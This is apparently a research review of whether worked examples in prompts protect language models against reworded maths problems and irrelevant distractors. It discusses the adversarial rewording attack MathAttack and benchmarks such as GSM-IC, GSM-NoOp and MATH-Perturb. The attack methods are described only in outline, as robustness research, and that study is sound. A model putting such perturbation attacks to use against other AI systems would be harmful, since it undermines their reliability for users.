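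A search of this kind also finds failures that have nothing to do with mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in a response as the answer, and so misread responses that put the answer in a box, as the prompt had asked. Exemplars seemed to improve accuracy because they led models to write answers in a form the programs could read. If MathAttack's scoring had a similar flaw, the search would have found it more often without exemplars, and some of the 21 points would reflect answers that were easier to score. Clean accuracy rose by only 3.6 points with exemplars, so misread answers can't have been common on the original problems, but a search over many versions could find them even if they were rare.

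Zhou and colleagues seem to have rerun the attack against the defended model, which is one requirement of a fair test. The average similarity between the altered problems and the originals varies from prompt to prompt, as one would expect from fresh searches. Of the altered problems that broke gpt-3.5-turbo without exemplars, only 21% also broke it with ordinary exemplars. Reusing those problems would therefore have suggested that exemplars fix nearly four-fifths of the failures, whereas under a new search they roughly halve the number of failures.

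### Exemplars made one model easier to attack

The group tried perturbed exemplars only on gpt-3.5-turbo. They tried ordinary exemplars on three more models, including Tsinghua University's six-billion-parameter ChatGLM2. The ordinary exemplars raised ChatGLM2's attack success rate from 56% to 65% on GSM8K and from 71% to 80% on MultiArith.

The two rises have different explanations. On GSM8K, exemplars raised ChatGLM2's clean accuracy from 54% to 65%, but its accuracy after the attack fell from 24% to 23%, so the attack could undo the whole gain. On MultiArith, exemplars cut clean accuracy from 71% to 37%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a weak ability to learn from the prompt. The statistical evidence that exemplars made ChatGLM2 more fragile is about as strong as the evidence that perturbed exemplars helped gpt-3.5-turbo, with ratios of 1.7 and 1.4, or 2.1 combined.

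For the other two models, both from Google, exemplars cut the success rate on GSM8K from 88% to 53% (Flan-T5-large) and from 83% to 45% (Flan-T5-xl). However, these small models solved at most a third of the original problems, so their rates are based on few problems.

The same paper introduced RobustMath, a fixed collection of 300 reworded problems that had each broken ChatGPT. The scores below are percentages.

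| Model | Originals, no exemplars | Originals, four exemplars | RobustMath, no exemplars | RobustMath, four exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | 47.08 | 54.67 | 36.67 | 33.67 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 17.76 | 26.17 | 6.00 | 20.33 |
| Flan-T5-large | 10.75 | 13.08 | 4.67 | 10.67 |

The pattern is the same here, although nobody searched for wordings that would make the tested model fail. Exemplars closed most of the gap for Flan-T5-xl in relative terms, raising its normalised accuracy from 34% to 78%. For ChatGLM2, they widened the gap from 10 points to 21. The group's version of Flan-T5-xl, fine-tuned on 200,000 word problems, scored 12.33% on RobustMath without exemplars, twice the original model's score, but exemplars lowered its scores on both sets.

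### GSM-IC: exemplars with an irrelevant sentence

GSM-IC tests distractors. Shi and colleagues took 100 GSM8K problems and wrote eight sentence templates for each, with blanks for a person and a number. The templates let them vary three things independently:

- The topic. In a problem about tickets for fairground rides, a sentence about somebody riding to the bus station counts as on topic, and one about somebody's shoe size as off topic.
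- The name. The person is either a relative or neighbour of someone in the story ("Jeanne's father") or a stranger ("Ada").
- The size of the number. It is either within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range.

They checked by hand that each sentence was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged. Sometimes they also had to edit the question. For example, when Kim's mother planted potatoes just before a question about how many saplings "she" had left, "she" was ambiguous, so they replaced it with "Kim". The full set has 58,052 problems. The experiments used 4,000 of them, about 40 variants of each original.

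The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and the prompt contained one example, the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples, with or without Liz's four peaches. The group tried three solution styles: a plain chain of thought; least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks the problem into smaller questions; and a Python program that a computer then runs.

They compared the perturbed exemplar with self-consistency over 20 sampled solutions and with an instruction at the top of the prompt: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." In the table, the first figure is the average accuracy on problems with a distractor, and the second is the strict score (macro accuracy) over the 100 original problems.

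| Defence | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% / 6% | 77.5% / 18% | 54.4% / 5% |
| Exemplar with distractor | 76.8% / 14% | 80.7% / 28% | 62.2% / 9% |
| Instruction | 77.8% / 15% | 80.6% / 25% | 56.7% / 6% |
| Exemplar with distractor and instruction | 78.1% / 17% | 82.8% / 28% | 63.2% / 12% |
| Self-consistency | 88.1% / 30% | 93.4% / 45% | 74.6% / 13% |

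Without distractors or defences, the model solved 95%, 94% and 83% of the 100 original problems. Adding a distractor to the exemplar therefore recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that chain-of-thought prompting had lost (4.4 of 22.6 points).

The loss in accuracy is probably overstated, because Shi and colleagues chose original problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. On a broader set of GSM8K problems, the same chain-of-thought prompt scored only 60%. The comparison between defences doesn't depend on the score on the original problems, because they tested every prompt on the same 4,000 altered problems.

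The 4.4-point gain from the perturbed exemplar would be about 4.5 standard errors if the 4,000 results were independent. They come from only 100 original problems, so the true ratio is lower. The strict scores count each original once, and their rise from 6 to 14 problems is 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. A real effect is likely because all three styles of solution improved on both measures, but every comparison used the same 100 problems and the same pair of exemplars.

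### The instruction and self-consistency

The instruction worked as well as the perturbed exemplar with two of the three prompting styles. With chain-of-thought prompting, using both was hardly better than using the instruction alone. Only the sentence about irrelevant information mattered, and a general line telling the model to solve grade-school problems had no significant effect by itself.

Shi and colleagues also tried the instruction on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model with more training in following instructions. It raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 71.3% with chain-of-thought prompting, and from 76.3% to 76.7% with least-to-most prompting. On questions about long reports of American football games, which naturally contain irrelevant detail, the instruction added 1.0 to 2.6 points across the two models. Shi and colleagues did not report testing the perturbed exemplar on text-davinci-003.

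Self-consistency helped far more than either change to the prompt. With a chain of thought, it removed over half of the errors on problems with distractors, while the perturbed exemplar removed about a sixth. It also required the most computation, since it needs 20 solutions per question. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the problems, so a better way of choosing among them could in principle have recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

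Even so, no combination of methods gave a strict score above 45%. The errors that survived self-consistency were concentrated in certain problems. If they had fallen at random, a model with an average of 88% would get all 40 variants right for fewer than 1% of the originals, but it did so for about 30%. (The published breakdown gives 29.0% for shorter problems and 28.3% for longer ones, which can't average to 30%, so one of these figures must be slightly off.)

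### Accuracy on ordinary problems

Shi and colleagues calculate normalised accuracy by dividing the model's score with the defence by its clean accuracy without the defence. Their results therefore can't show whether the perturbed exemplar and the instruction protect against distractors or just improve the model's arithmetic.

Their separate test on ordinary GSM8K problems is more useful. With the perturbed exemplar, accuracy went from 60.3% to 59.3% with a chain of thought, from 59.8% to 61.9% with least-to-most prompting and from 59.8% to 58.6% with programs. The instruction changed these scores by −1.5, +0.5 and +1.3 points. None of the changes is distinguishable from chance on about 1,000 problems. So the gains on GSM-IC seem specific to distractors. There is no sign that the exemplar or the instruction lowers accuracy on ordinary problems, although a test of this size could miss a loss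 of two or three points.

The group measured self-consistency's accuracy on unperturbed problems only for the 100 originals. Self-consistency raised accuracy on these from 95% to 96% with a chain of thought, from 94% to 99% with least-to-most prompting and from 83% to 91% with programs. For programs, therefore, part of the gain on problems with distractors is a general gain in accuracy.

As in MathAttack, adding an ordinary exemplar helped more than perturbing that exemplar. When the problems contained distractors, code-davinci-002 kept 66% of its clean accuracy with no exemplar and only a request to think step by step. It kept 76% with one ordinary exemplar and 81% with the perturbed one. The comparison is rough because the model solved only 44% of the original problems without an exemplar.

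Using more exemplars did not give more protection, however. Shi and colleagues compared their single exemplar with a well-known set of four, which included longer problems. The set of four raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. On problems that had distractors and took more than two steps, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.8% to 69.4%, and when the prompt also contained the instruction, it fell from 76.0% to 70.6%. They interpreted this as overfitting to the exemplars. The two prompts also contain different problems, so the cause could also be something in the four problems themselves.

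### What could a model learn from one exemplar?

The ordinary solved problem shows the form of a solution and an answer. The version with the peaches adds only the fact that a problem can contain a sentence the solution doesn't use. The instruction states the same fact, which would explain why the two defences had similar effects and why combining them added so little. Programs are the exception, with a gain of 7.8 points from the exemplar and 2.3 from the instruction. Perhaps the exemplar helps more there because it shows code with no variable for Liz's peaches, whereas the instruction doesn't show how to ignore a sentence in a program.

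The model might instead have learned a narrower rule, such as ignoring people who are new to the story, since Liz appears nowhere else in the exemplar. In that case the exemplar should help mainly with strangers such as Ada and much less with relatives such as Jeanne's father. But Shi and colleagues found that, with a chain of thought, accuracy rose more for distractors about relatives or neighbours (5.3 points) than for those about strangers (3.6 points). The other two styles followed the same pattern. Accuracy also rose for both on-topic and off-topic distractors, and for numbers of any size.

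The model may also have learned to ignore whatever comes just before the question, since the distractor is there in both the exemplar and the test problems. Or it could be ignoring objects that the question doesn't mention, such as peaches in a question about apples. That rule would fail on some of the distractors in *DAGGER* (2026), a study of problems in Bangla, because they give a number for the same kind of object but attach it to somebody else. In Natalia's problem, such a distractor might be "Her brother sold 15 clips in April." The altered problems in *DAGGER* contain 2.7 distractors on average, all tied to people and events already in the story so that a model can't filter them out by their wording alone.

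MathAttack and GSM-IC provide little evidence on whether an exemplar protects against perturbations it doesn't show. In both, the exemplars and the test problems had undergone the same kind of change, which is the most favourable case. Shi and colleagues' trial on SVAMP comes closest to a broader test. SVAMP is an older collection that alters the structure of elementary problems or asks new questions about the same facts. The exemplar with the peaches raised accuracy there by 1.5, 0.3 and 2.7 points, too little to rule out chance.

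*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that perturbed exemplars can substantially raise accuracy on test inputs perturbed in the same way, though it did not test arithmetic. Fifteen models labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, after seeing 32 exemplars. The perturbation added a negation, as in "I can't say that this film is wonderful", and the label was updated accordingly. On test sentences with the same kind of change, replacing all the ordinary exemplars with perturbed ones raised accuracy for 11 of the 15 models. Accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B rose from 46% to 94%.

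But that model scored 85% with no exemplars at all, so most of the apparent gain came from removing ordinary exemplars that had lowered its accuracy. The same perturbed exemplars also made many smaller models less accurate on unaltered sentences. Mixing the two kinds sometimes avoided this trade-off. With 8 of the 32 exemplars perturbed, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 37% to 85% on altered sentences and still labelled every unaltered one correctly. Word problems with distractors are a milder case because their answers don't change, but these results are a reason to compare perturbed exemplars with no exemplars as well as with ordinary ones.

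### Tests on newer models

Recent models may learn little from exemplars. After correcting the scoring, Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars improved the accuracy of weaker or older models, including LLaMA2-7B, on ordinary GSM8K problems, but not that of strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series. When they replaced half of the text in the exemplars with "XXX", the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models usually changed very little. A model that uses its exemplars so little could not learn much from a distractor inside one, though all of these tests used unperturbed problems.

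*MGSM-Pro*, by Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a replication of GSM-IC. They turned 248 grade-school problems into templates in nine languages, from English and Chinese to Yoruba and Twi, and drew five versions of each. Some versions have new names or numbers, and some also include an irrelevant sentence about a person in the story, for example that an uncle brings Janet 41 apples every week. They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS (20B) at its lowest reasoning effort, with either no exemplars or eight ordinary ones.

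| Version of the problems | English: no exemplars | English: eight exemplars | Nine languages: no exemplars | Nine languages: eight exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 97.6% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| New numbers | 88.9% | 91.1% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| New names and a distractor | 87.7% | 93.0% | 58.6% | 63.9% |
| New numbers and a distractor | 80.6% | 86.8% | 53.0% | 58.2% |

Ordinary exemplars raised accuracy by more than 5 points on average when the problems contained a distractor, but by less than 1 point on the original problems. The gain with distractors appeared in all nine languages. The difference between the two gains is better evidence that exemplars protect against distractors than a rise on both kinds of problem would be. MathAttack also reports a benefit from ordinary exemplars.

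Xu and colleagues then added irrelevant sentences to the exemplars and found results similar to those with ordinary exemplars. They give no figures, so there could still be a difference of a point or two. Shi and colleagues had found an extra benefit in the same comparison in 2023, but it did not reappear in Xu and colleagues' test on a model from 2025. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also seen little benefit from such exemplars on GSM-NoOp. One possible reason is that eight ordinary exemplars already provide most of what the model can use, whereas Shi and colleagues' prompt had only one.

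The gain from ordinary exemplars may not be typical of new models either. Xu and colleagues ran this experiment only on GPT-OSS (20B) because exemplars often made the other models worse. The stronger models also lost less accuracy to begin with, so even a perfect defence could add only a few points on problems like these. With no exemplars and little or no extended reasoning, new names and a distractor lowered English accuracy from 98.0% to 96.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, from 96.8% to 93.3% for GPT-5 and from 98.4% to 94.3% for DeepSeek V3.

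Even with exemplars in the prompt, models can make more mistakes as the number of distractors grows. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on artificial problems about the number of shops in various places, with between 1 and 15 irrelevant quantities added. The prompt contained five exemplars and a background section that spelled out the relevant relationships. On problems that took five steps, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The accuracy of final answers fell less. The experiment had no condition without exemplars, so the exemplars may have prevented an even larger fall.

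## When do correct examples fail to help, or do harm?

In GSM-IC and MathAttack, perturbed exemplars gave a few points of extra protection when the test questions were perturbed in the same way. In other experiments, equally correct exemplars either made no difference or led models to miss questions they had answered correctly without them.

### Five small kiwis

GSM-NoOp, a 2024 version of GSM-Symbolic, adds a distractor to each problem, a remark that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. "No-op" is a programmer's term for an operation that does nothing. In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so Sunday's total is 88 and the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and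 Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The stronger o1-preview made similar mistakes. In one problem, the task is to find what Liam should pay for school supplies now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. In another, the task is to find how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, if the buyer plans to donate a few of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models tend to convert statements into operations without understanding what the statements mean.

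The losses were far larger than those from new names and numbers. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic and 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, and o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The largest published drop, 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini, is measured from the model's score on the full GSM8K test set, so it includes the effect of new names and numbers. The remark alone lowered its score by about 63 points, from 80.7% to 18.0%.

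### Eight solved versions of the same question

All these scores come from prompts with the usual eight GSM8K exemplars. Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried two other sets of eight.

One set of eight exemplars consisted of solved GSM-Symbolic variants of the test question, without distractors. For Oliver's problem, the prompt would contain eight solutions that add Friday's fruit, Saturday's fruit and twice Friday's fruit, followed by the same question with new numbers and the remark about small kiwis. The other set came from different GSM-NoOp questions, each with its own distractor and a solution that ignores it. This second set is the GSM-IC defence with eight exemplars instead of one.

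Mirzadeh and colleagues published results for four models:

| Model | No distractor, usual exemplars | Distractor, usual exemplars | Distractor, same question solved eight times | Distractor, eight other questions with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 16.2% | 62.5% | 14.5% |
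| Gemma-2B | 8.2% | 4.7% | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Exemplars with distractors raised none of the four models' scores by more than a point, and they lowered Phi-3-medium's by nearly 7 points. Solved versions of the same question barely helped Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8B-Instruct, but they raised Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B far above their scores on problems without distractors.

Gemma-2B solves only about one in twelve GSM-Symbolic problems with the usual exemplars, so it is unlikely to have worked out which remarks matter. It more likely copied the pattern of the eight solutions and put in the new numbers. Copying helps in Oliver's problem because no step in the pattern uses the small kiwis, so it gives the correct answer, 190.

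Two things may explain why the two stronger models, Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8B-Instruct, didn't do the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected the eight solutions to make it clear that the extra remark was irrelevant, but none of the eight versions mentions the size of the fruit. A reader who first sees such a remark in the ninth version could reasonably think it is there for a reason. The two stronger models have also had extra training to follow instructions, which may make them more inclined to act on everything in a question. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B are base models, trained only to continue text, but they are also weaker, and four models aren't enough to separate the effect of instruction training from that of general ability.

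### Were the distractors really irrelevant?

A model that subtracts the small kiwis may be treating their mention as a sign that they matter to the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a re-test published online in 2026, explores this idea. Apple had not released the original problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then labelled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

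Only 117 of the 945 questions had distractors that passed as truly irrelevant. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy dropped almost as much as in 2024. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, none distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o had lost about 32 points in the original study, so the type of distractor matters a great deal, but a test with 117 questions could easily miss a loss of three or four points.

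The filter may be unreliable. It kept a remark that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in an earlier month, but rejected one that some items had been on sale for €12 each "last month". Most people would probably ignore both. Because the judge was also a language model, the filter may have removed distractors that confuse language models as well as those that are ambiguous to people. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the distractors, compared with the first judge's 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. However, agreement between the two judges was low, and labels from people would be better evidence.

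Ambiguity could explain why the eight clean solutions failed to help the stronger models, since these solutions don't show what to do with an extra remark. It explains less well why exemplars with distractors failed, since eight demonstrations of ignoring such remarks should have resolved any doubt about what the questioner wanted.

### An old solution for a new problem

MATH-Perturb (2025) tests more directly what happens when an exemplar resembles the question but the method has changed. Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems, and wrote a simple and a hard modification of each. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one. They gave 18 models each modified problem twice, once alone and once after the original problem and its solution.

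In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three were sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard modification, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. This requires the three to be in a row and the middle person to present second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

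Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 even when the original problem was not in the prompt. It solved the modified problem in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes came from reducing the new condition to the old one. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers to hard modifications from each of two models and attributed 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and 40% of o1-mini's to this kind of memorisation. An exemplar that spells out the old method could make this mistake more likely.

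### Errors repaired and errors caused

On simple modifications, including the original problem's solution in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 10.4 points across the 18 models. GPT-4o no longer had to find the method itself, and its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 77.1%, higher than the 67.0% it scored on the original problems with no exemplar.

On hard modifications, the average gain was only 2.0 points. Across all the models, the exemplar corrected 509 wrong answers but turned 410 right answers into wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, calculated from the published counts.

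| Model | Simple: without and with original | Hard: without and with original | Hard: errors repaired | Hard: errors caused | Hard: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0%, 95.0% | 78.5%, 78.5% | 24 | 24 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0%, 77.1% | 39.4%, 43.0% | 41 | 31 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4%, 83.2% | 38.7%, 49.5% | 57 | 27 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6%, 57.0% | 27.2%, 26.9% | 31 | 32 | 42% |
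| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5%, 36.6% | 10.0%, 10.8% | 20 | 18 | 64% |
| MetaMath-13B | 7.5%, 11.1% | 5.7%, 3.6% | 5 | 11 | 69% |

Huang and colleagues report that the misleading effect is larger for large models, but this depends on what the errors are divided by. They count the errors caused by the exemplar as a share of all the errors a model makes with the exemplar in the prompt. This share is 40% for o1-mini, which makes few errors, and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B, which makes many. The order reverses when the same errors are counted as a share of the answers that were correct without the exemplar, which gives 11% for o1-mini and 64% for Llama-3.1-8B. This second measure is closer to the attack success rate, and it shows the strongest models were the least affected.

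Some of the 410 new errors are due to chance rather than to the exemplar misleading the model. A model that gets a problem right half the time will often switch between right and wrong whatever the prompt contains. If o1-mini had the same 78.5% chance of solving each hard problem, two runs with an identical prompt would differ on about 47 problems in each direction, nearly twice the 24 that Huang and colleagues observed. The real probabilities vary between problems, so the number would be lower, but chance could still explain much of the switching. A second run without the exemplar would have shown how much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repairs exceed its new errors by 3.3 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain its net gain. Claude 3 Opus is borderline at 2.0, and chance could explain the net change for each of the other 16 models.

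Wrong answers that match the answer to the original problem would be better evidence that the exemplar misled the model. Huang and colleagues published a count of these only for prompts without the exemplar, where such answers made up less than 10% of the errors on hard modifications for all but three models. They also separated repairs from new errors only for hard modifications, so it's unclear whether the exemplar caused fewer errors on simple ones.

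### An unrelated exemplar can be worse

Some of the damage may come from having any exemplar in the prompt. Huang and colleagues retested 15 of the models, replacing the original problem with a random one from the same branch of mathematics. On hard modifications, 13 of the 15 did worse with the random exemplar than with none, and the average loss was 2.6 points. The average loss on simple modifications was about the same, but some models lost much more. NuminaMath-7B, for example, fell from 40.1% to 24.7%.

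*TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotionally worded problems, found a similar drop in accuracy on grade-school arithmetic. Adding eight ordinary exemplars to the prompt lowered average accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 80.9% to 74.9% across the study's twelve open models. The study suggests that the simple exemplars constrained the models' style of reasoning. Emotional rewording still lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on average when the exemplars were in the prompt, which is less than the 6-point drop the exemplars caused on ordinary problems.

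The original problem seems to be a more useful exemplar than a random one. It did better for 14 of the 15 models on hard modifications, by 4.7 points on average, and by 14.2 points on simple ones. Even when the original method no longer works, the solution may contain a formula or an idea that does. So the exemplar's information helps more often than it harms, but it helps much less when the method has changed.

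Choosing exemplars by similarity doesn't avoid the problem. Some systems search a library of solved problems for the one most like the user's question and put it in the prompt. Huang and colleagues checked whether such a search, given a modified problem, would find its original among all 279. The original nearly always came first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.986 for hard modifications and 0.995 for simple ones (1 would mean first every time). A small edit that changes the method barely changes the text, so a similarity search can't distinguish solutions that still apply from those that don't.

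*From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a related failure in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. When an exemplar and a question share a lot of wording, the models often treat them as equivalent and copy steps or even the conclusion. In the paper's illustration, an exemplar about forming two four-digit numbers from the digits 1 to 8 splits the digits into groups that each add up to about 18. The model carries this split over to a question about divisibility by 22 and concludes that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18. If the new question uses each digit once, this step is true, because the two sums must both be 18 for the number to be divisible by 11. The example is then weaker evidence of harm, although the model still had the wrong reason for the step.

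### Exemplars as a mixture of evidence

Qiu and colleagues offered a general account of such results in May 2026. They examine the gap between an exemplar's correctness, which depends only on whether its answer is right, and its utility, which depends on whether it helps with the questions that follow.

They define utility by leaving an exemplar out. Let D be the set of exemplars in the prompt, Q the kind of question in the test, and R_Q(D) the share of those questions that the model gets wrong with D in the prompt. The utility of exemplar i is then

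R_Q(D without i) − R_Q(D).

An exemplar's utility is the increase in the model's error rate when the exemplar is removed, so a positive value means the exemplar helps. In a hypothetical case, removing an exemplar that contains a distractor lowers the error rate on clean questions from 50% to 47% but raises it on questions with distractors from 60% to 63%. The same correct exemplar then has a utility of −3 percentage points on clean questions and +3 on questions with distractors.

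To explain why this happens, Qiu and colleagues treat the prompt as a mixture of evidence. If a fraction ρ of the exemplars is perturbed, the evidence is

(1 − ρ) × clean + ρ × perturbed.

The model infers the task from the mix of exemplars in its prompt, including which details matter, how to treat distractors and how to write the solution. Perturbed exemplars still demonstrate the right task, but they can bias the model towards treating the next question as perturbed too. This may lower accuracy if that question is clean.

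A model may not weight all exemplars equally, so the account replaces ρ, the share of exemplars that are perturbed, with an effective share m, the total weight on the perturbed exemplars. If 4 of 16 exemplars are perturbed, ρ is 25%. If the model gives each perturbed exemplar twice the weight of a clean one, m is 8/20, or 40%. Each perturbed exemplar has a weight w of 10%, and removing one lowers m to (m − w)/(1 − w), or about 33%. Removing it helps on questions where a higher m raises the error rate, so the exemplar has negative utility there. Its utility is positive on questions where a higher m lowers the error rate.

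The account explains why the same exemplar can help in one test and harm in another. It is hard to check, though, because nobody has measured the weights, and almost any result fits some choice of weights and some effect of m on errors. Qiu and colleagues call it an explanatory abstraction, not a complete description of the mechanism.

Not all of the paper's results fit its simplest reading, that perturbed exemplars help with questions perturbed in the same way. Such exemplars did help most models in the film-review experiment. But when all 32 exemplars contained the negation, Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on similarly altered sentences fell from 39% to 16%, and Gemma-4-2B's fell from 46% to 29%. There were only two possible labels, so scores this far below 50% mean that the models were systematically choosing the wrong one.

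### Word problems with 16 exemplars

For word problems, Qiu and colleagues used PROBLEMATHIC, a collection with clean and distractor versions of simple and complex problems. They put 16 exemplars in the prompt and perturbed 0, 4, 8, 12 or all 16 of them by adding irrelevant quantities, leaving the solutions and answers unchanged. For instance, they added the weight of the marbles before and after to an exemplar about adding 7 marbles to 4. They tested three sizes of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

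| Problems | Llama-2 size | 0 perturbed | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7B | 79.0% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 76.0% | 69.6% |
| Simple | 13B | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Simple | 70B | 73.5% | 73.8% | 73.5% | 72.2% | 67.1% |
| Complex | 7B | 50.5% | 46.8% | 45.1% | 37.9% | 28.2% |
| Complex | 13B | 55.9% | 56.6% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| Complex | 70B | 53.4% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 56.9% | 55.9% |

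The test questions were clean in every condition, so the experiment measures whether perturbed exemplars reduce accuracy on ordinary problems, not whether they defend against distractors.

This side effect was severe for the smallest model, Llama-2-7B. With all 16 exemplars perturbed, it solved 28.2% of the complex problems, little more than half its score with clean exemplars, and it lost 9 points on simple problems. The 13B model lost nothing on either set, and the 70B model lost 6 points on simple problems only. All three losses exceed three standard errors, judging by the spread between runs.

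Keeping a few clean exemplars avoided most of the loss on simple problems. With 12 perturbed and 4 clean exemplars, Llama-2-7B lost 3 points and the 70B model about 1, compared with 9 and 6 when all the exemplars were perturbed. On complex problems, the 7B model lost nearly 13 points with the same mix.

The cause may be formatting rather than confusion about which numbers matter. The prompt required answers in JSON, a structured data format, with a limit of 256 tokens. The two larger models did worse than the 7B model on simple problems even with clean exemplars, which is more likely to reflect formatting than arithmetic. Perturbed exemplars could have lowered accuracy in a similar way if they led to longer or badly formatted answers. Qiu and colleagues also mention format-following as a possible factor. The published results for word problems include no condition without exemplars, so they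 don't show whether perturbed exemplars were worse than none.

Their experiment on logic puzzles does include that condition, and it covers newer models. The perturbed exemplars contained extra facts in a shuffled order, and the test questions were again clean. On the hardest puzzles, Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.5% with no exemplars, 74.5% with eight clean ones and 67.6% with eight perturbed ones. Perturbed exemplars were therefore about 7 points worse than clean ones but 11 points better than none. Gemma-4-31B, a stronger model, scored 87.3%, 85.9% and 84.6% in the same three conditions, so neither kind of exemplar helped it, and perturbing them lowered its score by only 1.3 points.

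### How this compares with GSM-IC

In GSM-IC, adding a distractor to the exemplar helped on questions that also contained distractors. This gain need not contradict the Llama-2 results, because the comparable test is on ordinary GSM8K questions, where Shi and colleagues found no change distinguishable from chance. Llama-2-13B behaved similarly, with changes of +1.5 and +0.2. The outlier is Llama-2-7B, which lost 22 points on complex problems.

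The GSM-NoOp test with exemplars from other questions is a closer match to GSM-IC's main test, because both the exemplars and the questions contained distractors. Yet the exemplars helped in GSM-IC and not in GSM-NoOp. The two experiments differ in at least three ways:

| | GSM-IC | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | a sentence about another person, such as a shoe size | a remark about things in the problem, such as small kiwis |
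| Exemplars | one | eight |
| Models | code-davinci-002 | Phi-3-medium, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B |

Neither experiment can show which of these differences was responsible. The MGSM-Pro study by Xu and colleagues used distractors more like those in GSM-IC, but with eight exemplars, and also found no clear benefit from adding distractors to the exemplars. This hints that harder distractors do not fully explain the failure on GSM-NoOp. The number of exemplars may also matter, although the MGSM-Pro study used a newer model as well.

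### Which explanations can the data separate?

The best-supported factor is how well the exemplar matches the question. MATH-Perturb gave each model the same exemplar before a simple and a hard modification, and the average gain was 10.4 points on simple modifications and 2.0 on hard ones. The comparison is imperfect because hard modifications are also more difficult to solve, and a weak model may fail them with any exemplar. But ability can't be the whole explanation. Without the exemplar, Claude 3 Opus scored 41.9% on simple modifications and GPT-4o scored 39.4% on hard ones, so both had about the same room to improve. With it, Claude 3 Opus gained 26 points and GPT-4o gained less than 4.

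Correct examples can fail to help even when they match the question in wording, as MATH-Perturb's hard modifications show, or in method. On GSM-NoOp, the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question that used the right method, but two of the four models still acted on the distractor. Examples may need to match the question in wording, method and treatment of extra information. Mirzadeh and colleagues could have tested this by including the distractor in the solved versions too, but they published no such condition.

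The kind of distractor clearly affects how much accuracy a model loses. The re-test of GSM-NoOp is evidence of this, and Shi and colleagues also found that distractors sharing more words with the problem reduced accuracy more, while the size of the number in the distractor made little difference. It is less clear whether exemplars protect better against some distractors than others. Within GSM-IC, the perturbed exemplar helped with every kind, but no experiment has tested one model with the same exemplars on both GSM-IC's sentences and GSM-NoOp's remarks.

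Side effects vary with model size, but not consistently. In the logic puzzles, smaller models from the same family usually lost more accuracy when the exemplars contained distractors. On simple word problems, though, Llama-2-70B lost 6 points and the 13B model lost none. Size is also hard to separate from how a model uses exemplars. If strong models largely ignore the reasoning in exemplars, as Cheng and colleagues found, exemplars would do little to mislead or protect them.

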